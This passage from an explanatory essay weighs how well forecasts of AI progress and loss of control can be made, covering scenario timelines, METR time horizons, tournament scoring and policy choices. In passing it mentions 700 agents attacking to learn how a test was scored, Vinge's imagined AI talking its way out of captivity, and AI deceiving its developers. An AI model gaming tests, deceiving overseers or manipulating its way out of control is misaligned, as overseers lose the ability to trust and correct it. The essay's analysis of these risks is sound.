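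Dividing the scenario's timeline by such a figure gives new dates. The scenario put the change from fully automated programming to superintelligence in 2027, which was 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that becomes about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it becomes August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than these because they thought companies would add chips and staff more slowly.

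Accuracy varied widely between predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5. METR's time horizon was growing at 104 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against the curve the forecasters intended, and at 66 per cent when measured against the one they had published by mistake. Averaging all the predictions individually, instead of by category, raises the overall score from about 65 to 75 per cent.

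#### What changed during 2026

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

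The biggest revision followed METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up research by as much as AI 2027 had predicted for five months later. In February, this speed-up had been one of the measures that lagged behind the scenario. AI progress may now be ahead of the scenario on the measure that matters most to it, but the speed-up is among the hardest measures to estimate, and METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

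thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, argues that many people were correcting an earlier failure to react, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much of this acceleration themselves. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because they would then make it at once. All three of Kokotajlo's revisions in 2026 were towards earlier dates. By chance alone that would happen about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence that he had been reacting too slowly.

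### Optimism about adoption and effects

Forecasts of what AI will do outside tests have often been too optimistic. In 2016 Mark Fields, then head of Ford, overestimated the technology when he promised a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing services by 2021. Ford never sold one. In the same year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. AI now reads many scans well, but hospitals still employ radiologists, so Hinton was wrong mainly about how hospitals would use it.

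Participants in the 2022 tournament also misjudged climate technology, which progressed more slowly than they expected. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000. Both forecasts depended on companies building expensive equipment, whereas a new AI model can raise a test score as soon as its developer finishes training it.

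Some forecasts of adoption were too low. Todd reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the industry's leading companies may turn out to be too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

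Forecasters could therefore learn quite a lot about revenue from the best test scores since 2024, but very little about employment. Naam found a similar gap inside AI companies, where models completed much shorter research tasks than their test results implied.

### From test scores to control

The forecasters have been most accurate about things people can measure, such as test scores and sales, over one to three years. A forecast of losing control of AI by 2050 covers 24 years and concerns something nobody has measured. The outcome also depends on how people respond to the risk, because a government or company that expects to lose control of AI may slow its development.

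The recent underestimates are a reason to take early dates seriously, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular early date. If past errors are used to correct the expert panel's median date for AGI, 2050, the result depends heavily on which error is chosen. FrontierMath scores came close to Todd's 2030 forecast in about a quarter of the time he expected, and dividing the remaining 24 years by four gives 2032. Simon's twenty-year forecast remains unfulfilled after more than sixty years, and multiplying 24 years by three gives 2098. Recent errors are probably more relevant than Simon's because today's forecasters can study working systems, but the recent errors cover a very short period.

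The underestimates also do not show that every low probability about AI is too low. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance and it happened, but that does not show that their 0.38 per cent for extinction is equally unreliable. Many of the 38 questions in the tournament asked about unlikely events that did not happen, which is partly why the rule of predicting no change did so well. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend to predict next year's test scores, but they cannot extrapolate from those scores to people permanently losing control. Even thezvi, who thinks AI might take control out of human hands in 2027, warns that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as expected rather than possible.

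More tournament questions will have answers in 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on the risks to humanity. If they do, their record would be the first evidence from this tournament about whose long-range estimates to trust more.

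## What limits a forecast of AI to mid-century?

Better data would solve some of the problems with forecasting AI to 2050, but not all of them.

### Small differences in a growth rate

METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that AI can complete, doubled roughly every seven months before 2024 and has doubled roughly every four months since. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow by a factor of $2^6$, or 64, in two years, to more than four months of full-time work. If it goes back to doubling every seven months, it will grow by a factor of $2^{24/7}$, or about 11, in two years, to about three weeks of full-time work.

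If the trend continues to 2050, even the slower rate gives a horizon of more than ten billion years of full-time work. Nobody has tasks that long, so the trend must end or lose its meaning long before then, but the trend alone can't be used to predict when.

Trend lines are a poor guide to the year in which AI will reach a given level, but a better guide to whether it will get there by 2050, because that forecast is much less sensitive to the doubling rate. To grow from 12 hours to one working year by 2050, the horizon would have to double only about every 39 months. Naam found a horizon of 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI, at a stricter success rate. Starting from there, the horizon would have to double about every 22 months.

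### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that experts became less accurate as they forecast further ahead. People sometimes cite this as evidence that the accuracy of expert forecasts falls towards chance within five years. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that most of the forecasts he called long-term covered only the next three to five years. Most forecasts in his later project covered the next one to six months.

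Many older long-range forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 counts. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether a mistaken forecast was a firm prediction or a guess.

Tetlock had also asked a few questions about the next 25 years, and the last of those came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The nuclear specialists also beat a rule that used the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. With each extra year,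 errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

Some 25-year forecasts are therefore much better than guesswork. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes, whereas AI changes quickly and researchers still argue about what drives it. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period. Their 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 spent about a minute on each country.

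One of the 1997 questions is a closer match, because it concerned a disaster with no recent precedent. The nuclear specialists gave an 11 per cent chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18 per cent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores for an imaginary history in which nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists scored worse in that history, which shows that a forecaster who underestimates disasters can have an excellent record until one happens.

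### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives loss of control by 2030 a probability of 0.5 per cent, another gives it 5 per cent, and nothing happens, their scores are

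$$0.005^2 = 0.000025 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05^2 = 0.0025$$

One estimate is ten times the other, yet their scores differ by only about 0.0025. On an ordinary question, someone who gave 70 per cent to an event that happened would score 0.07 better than someone who gave it 60 per cent. That gap is about 28 times as large, so a little luck on ordinary questions can easily hide a large error about a catastrophe.

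The logarithmic score penalizes missed disasters more heavily. A forecaster who gave an event the probability $f$ scores $-\ln f$ if it happens and $-\ln(1-f)$ if it does not, and higher scores are worse. If people lost control of AI, forecasters who had given that outcome probabilities of 0.5% and 5% would score 5.3 and 3.0. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this rule for catastrophes because it gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss them. But if people kept control, the scores would be 0.005 and 0.051, so a forecaster who had greatly exaggerated the risk would be penalized very little.

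Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) uses a thought experiment to show how little a track record reveals about a forecaster's accuracy on rare events. Two forecasters know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for there to be a 95 per cent chance that the more accurate one has the better record.

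Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages uncertain forecasters to give high figures. Someone who finds 0.01 and 10 per cent equally plausible gets the best average score by reporting about 5 per cent. But 5 per cent is also the right figure for that person to act on, so the incentive is weak evidence that the estimates are inflated.

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. People might survive a loss of control over AI, but a forecaster who expected one would have little hope of being rewarded for predicting it. Track records cannot settle whether the risk is 0.5 or 5 per cent. They can show who forecasts other things well, but in the 2022 tournament that skill had almost no connection with how worried participants were.

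### Comparisons and missing evidence

Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. Tetlock has defended this method even for events that look unique. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had done so before, though forecasters could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual comparisons for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, arguing that these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

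Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroid impacts without having observed one, because they have observed thousands of small ones and the same physics applies to both. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook's questions about small losses may similarly help forecast accidents, but they are less useful for forecasting loss of control. People learn from the accidents they survive, and an AI system they can't switch off differs in more than scale from one they can.

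With advanced AI, people may be unable to list all the possible events. Before July 2026, for example, a careful list of dangers could easily have left out an attack by 700 agents looking for clues about how a test was scored. *Dark Speculation* (2025) starts its discussion of this problem with a lesser one, described by the economist Frank Knight in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities.

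Some ignorance is easier to reduce. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die on which a person has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The person might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. The true chance could be anything from one in six to four in six, depending on the unseen sides, and looking at them would settle it.

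AI companies withhold some evidence that forecasters could use, including what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project still changed its forecasts within a week because of what METR could publish. Governments could reduce the uncertainty this secrecy causes by requiring companies to disclose more, but most of the uncertainty about 2050 would remain even with complete access to today's data.

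### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast of the risk of losing control of AI could change that risk, because governments may respond to it. For example, the risk might be 20 per cent if governments ignore it and 2 per cent if they act, and they might act only when the published figure is above 10 per cent. Publishing a figure above 10 per cent would then prompt them to act, reducing the risk to 2 per cent, while any other figure would leave the risk at 20 per cent, so no single published figure would be accurate.

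A commenter on Isaac's *stop talking about p doom* complains that people who give a "P(doom)", an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, usually do not specify what they assume people will do about the risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that this omission is a bigger problem for AI than for asteroids. An astronomer can calculate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. There is no similar starting point for AI, because people build it, and making it do what they want is part of making a good product.

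Warnings are also hard to judge afterwards. Before 2000, engineers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits, and few important systems failed. People still argue about whether the danger was exaggerated or the engineers removed it.

### Predicting something more intelligent

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought forecasts would fail for a more basic reason. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded". Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He still wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

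A common reply uses chess. An amateur cannot predict a world champion's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the champion. But the amateur can confidently predict who will win. In the Elo rating system, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99.

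Vinge himself made a prediction of this kind. He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner in a house who can talk to their masters, but whose masters think a million times more slowly. Half a minute for the masters would give the prisoner nearly a year to think. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that led to freedom, although he did not say what the advice would be.

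The chess reply relies on the kind of facts we lack about AI. In chess, both players are trying to win, and their ratings come from many earlier games. Nobody knows what goals a future AI would have, or how it would perform against people trying to stop it. The starting position also matters. A good club player would have a real chance against a grandmaster who began without a queen, and people begin with an advantage over AI because they control the power stations and chip factories.

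Vinge's argument is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about how a superior AI would take over, or what the world would be like afterwards. People can still estimate whether such an AI would succeed. The argument also matters little for the gradual route, which does not require superior intelligence.

### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on these forecasts partly on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's unexplained guess does not provide one. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden many people because of a risk those people might reasonably doubt.

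Narayanan and Kapoor worry that officials misread estimates of P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

Harford criticises the habit of exchanging P(doom) estimates in conversation, and wonders whether it is a way to start serious discussion of AI or to avoid it. He recalls planners at a mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them much, because they had not seriously considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Some safety researchers share his dislike of the habit. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*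 reports that Neel Nanda refused to give an interviewer a figure, partly because asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies that they matter more than they do.

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues for stating even uncertain forecasts as percentages. People who avoid percentages still use phrases such as "very unlikely", which could describe a trip to Pluto by 2050 or a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is far less likely. A percentage expresses the same judgement more clearly, and it need not imply that the forecaster knows much about the subject.

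Decisions can also imply estimates of risk. If a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a $10 trillion disaster, it pays for itself when the risk is above 0.2 per cent. A government that rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were lower, even if nobody mentions a figure, but we can't infer its exact estimate from the decision. A government might also reject the precaution because it doubts the measure would work or believes it has no right to impose it.

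Both sides largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities, but disagree about whether these particular probabilities are good enough to use. The post points out that 50 per cent is the right answer both for a fair coin and for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, which is true for a single bet. The two cases differ for policy, because a few test throws could change the second estimate a great deal, so it may be worth making them before deciding.

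Narayanan and Kapoor also have trouble keeping to their own standard. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but this too is a prediction with no record of similar cases. A reader asks how they can be confident of it if forecasts in this field are so unreliable.

### Better questions and other ways to score

Forecasters can avoid some of the trouble with warnings by giving a separate estimate for each response, such as 20 per cent if governments do nothing and 2 per cent if they act. But these estimates do not necessarily show what effect an action would have. If governments paused AI only after a frightening incident, futures with a pause might be riskier than futures without one, even though the pause reduced the risk.

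Early indicators give forecasters something to check before mid-century. For example, a warning sign might be expected in 80 per cent of the futures where people lose control of AI and 40 per cent of those where they don't. Seeing it should then raise a 5 per cent estimate of losing control to about 9.5 per cent, and not seeing it should lower the estimate to about 1.7 per cent. Agreeing on such percentages is difficult, however. In the 2023 study of disagreement, even one of the best indicators would have narrowed the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point.

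Researchers can also score forecasters immediately by how well they predict one another's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this worked as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. The 2022 tournament also used this method, which assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth. If there is little evidence, the safest guess about other people's answers may be the median from the last tournament. Estimates could then converge without becoming more accurate.

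### AI forecasters

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives figures behind the claim that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best AI systems scored 68.8, a typical superforecaster 68.9 and an ordinary person 62.8. Giving every question a 50% probability would score 50, and answering every question correctly with complete certainty would score 100. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

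de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest in August, including first. He compares such results to exhibition matches, and he works with a company that makes one of the systems. He thinks their great advantage is speed, since an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One of them read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

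AI forecasters have been weaker on conditional questions, which matter most for AI risk. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI's model may have solved one in September.

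Researchers could test long-range forecasting without waiting decades by training a model only on old texts and asking it to predict the years that followed. But success at predicting the twentieth century would be only limited evidence that a model could forecast AI in the twenty-first.

Harford adds that officials who simply ask a machine for a figure miss a useful discussion, even if the figure is accurate. Scenario planning is useful partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. The most powerful companies also control the systems, and some would have a financial interest in the answer.

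### Deciding without a reliable number

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns governments not to wait for experts to agree, because they may keep disagreeing until events show who is right. It recommends investments that would be useful in many futures. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay sensibly adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

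An invented example shows how people with very different estimates could support the same policy. Losing control would cost 10,000 units. Cheap precautions cost 10 and reduce the risk by a quarter, while a long halt to AI development costs 1,000 and reduces it by three quarters. The expected total cost of each option is then:

| Risk if nobody acts | Do nothing | Cheap precautions | Long halt |
|---|---|---|---|
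| 0.1% | 10 | 17.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 85 | 1,025 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 760 | 1,250 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 3,010 | 2,000 |

The precautions are the best choice for any risk between 0.4 and about 20 per cent, so people whose estimates fall in that range do not have to settle their disagreement before acting. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1 per cent loses only 7.5 units by accepting the precautions.

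The result depends just as much on how bad the loss would be, so two people who agree about the probability may still want opposite policies. If the loss were a thousand times greater, the halt would be the best choice at any risk above about 0.02 per cent. Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which could justify almost any measure at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

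The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that if the risk of losing control of AI is substantial, people will need to do a great deal of technical and institutional work in advance. Waiting for clear evidence may leave too little time for that work if AI progresses extremely fast and often deceives its developers. But preparation also takes resources, and the danger may never arise.

Unreliable forecasts are a reason to be especially careful with irreversible steps, such as publishing model weights, which a company cannot then recall. A government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, though its companies may have lost ground to foreign rivals by then.

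*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that some AI company leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, which would be too soon to complete many preparations. It recommends starting at once and prioritizing measures that people can carry out quickly. A company could hold a rehearsal within weeks for shutting down its own agents. An international treaty might take years, so governments that want one in time would have to begin negotiating while forecasters still disagree about whether it will be necessary.
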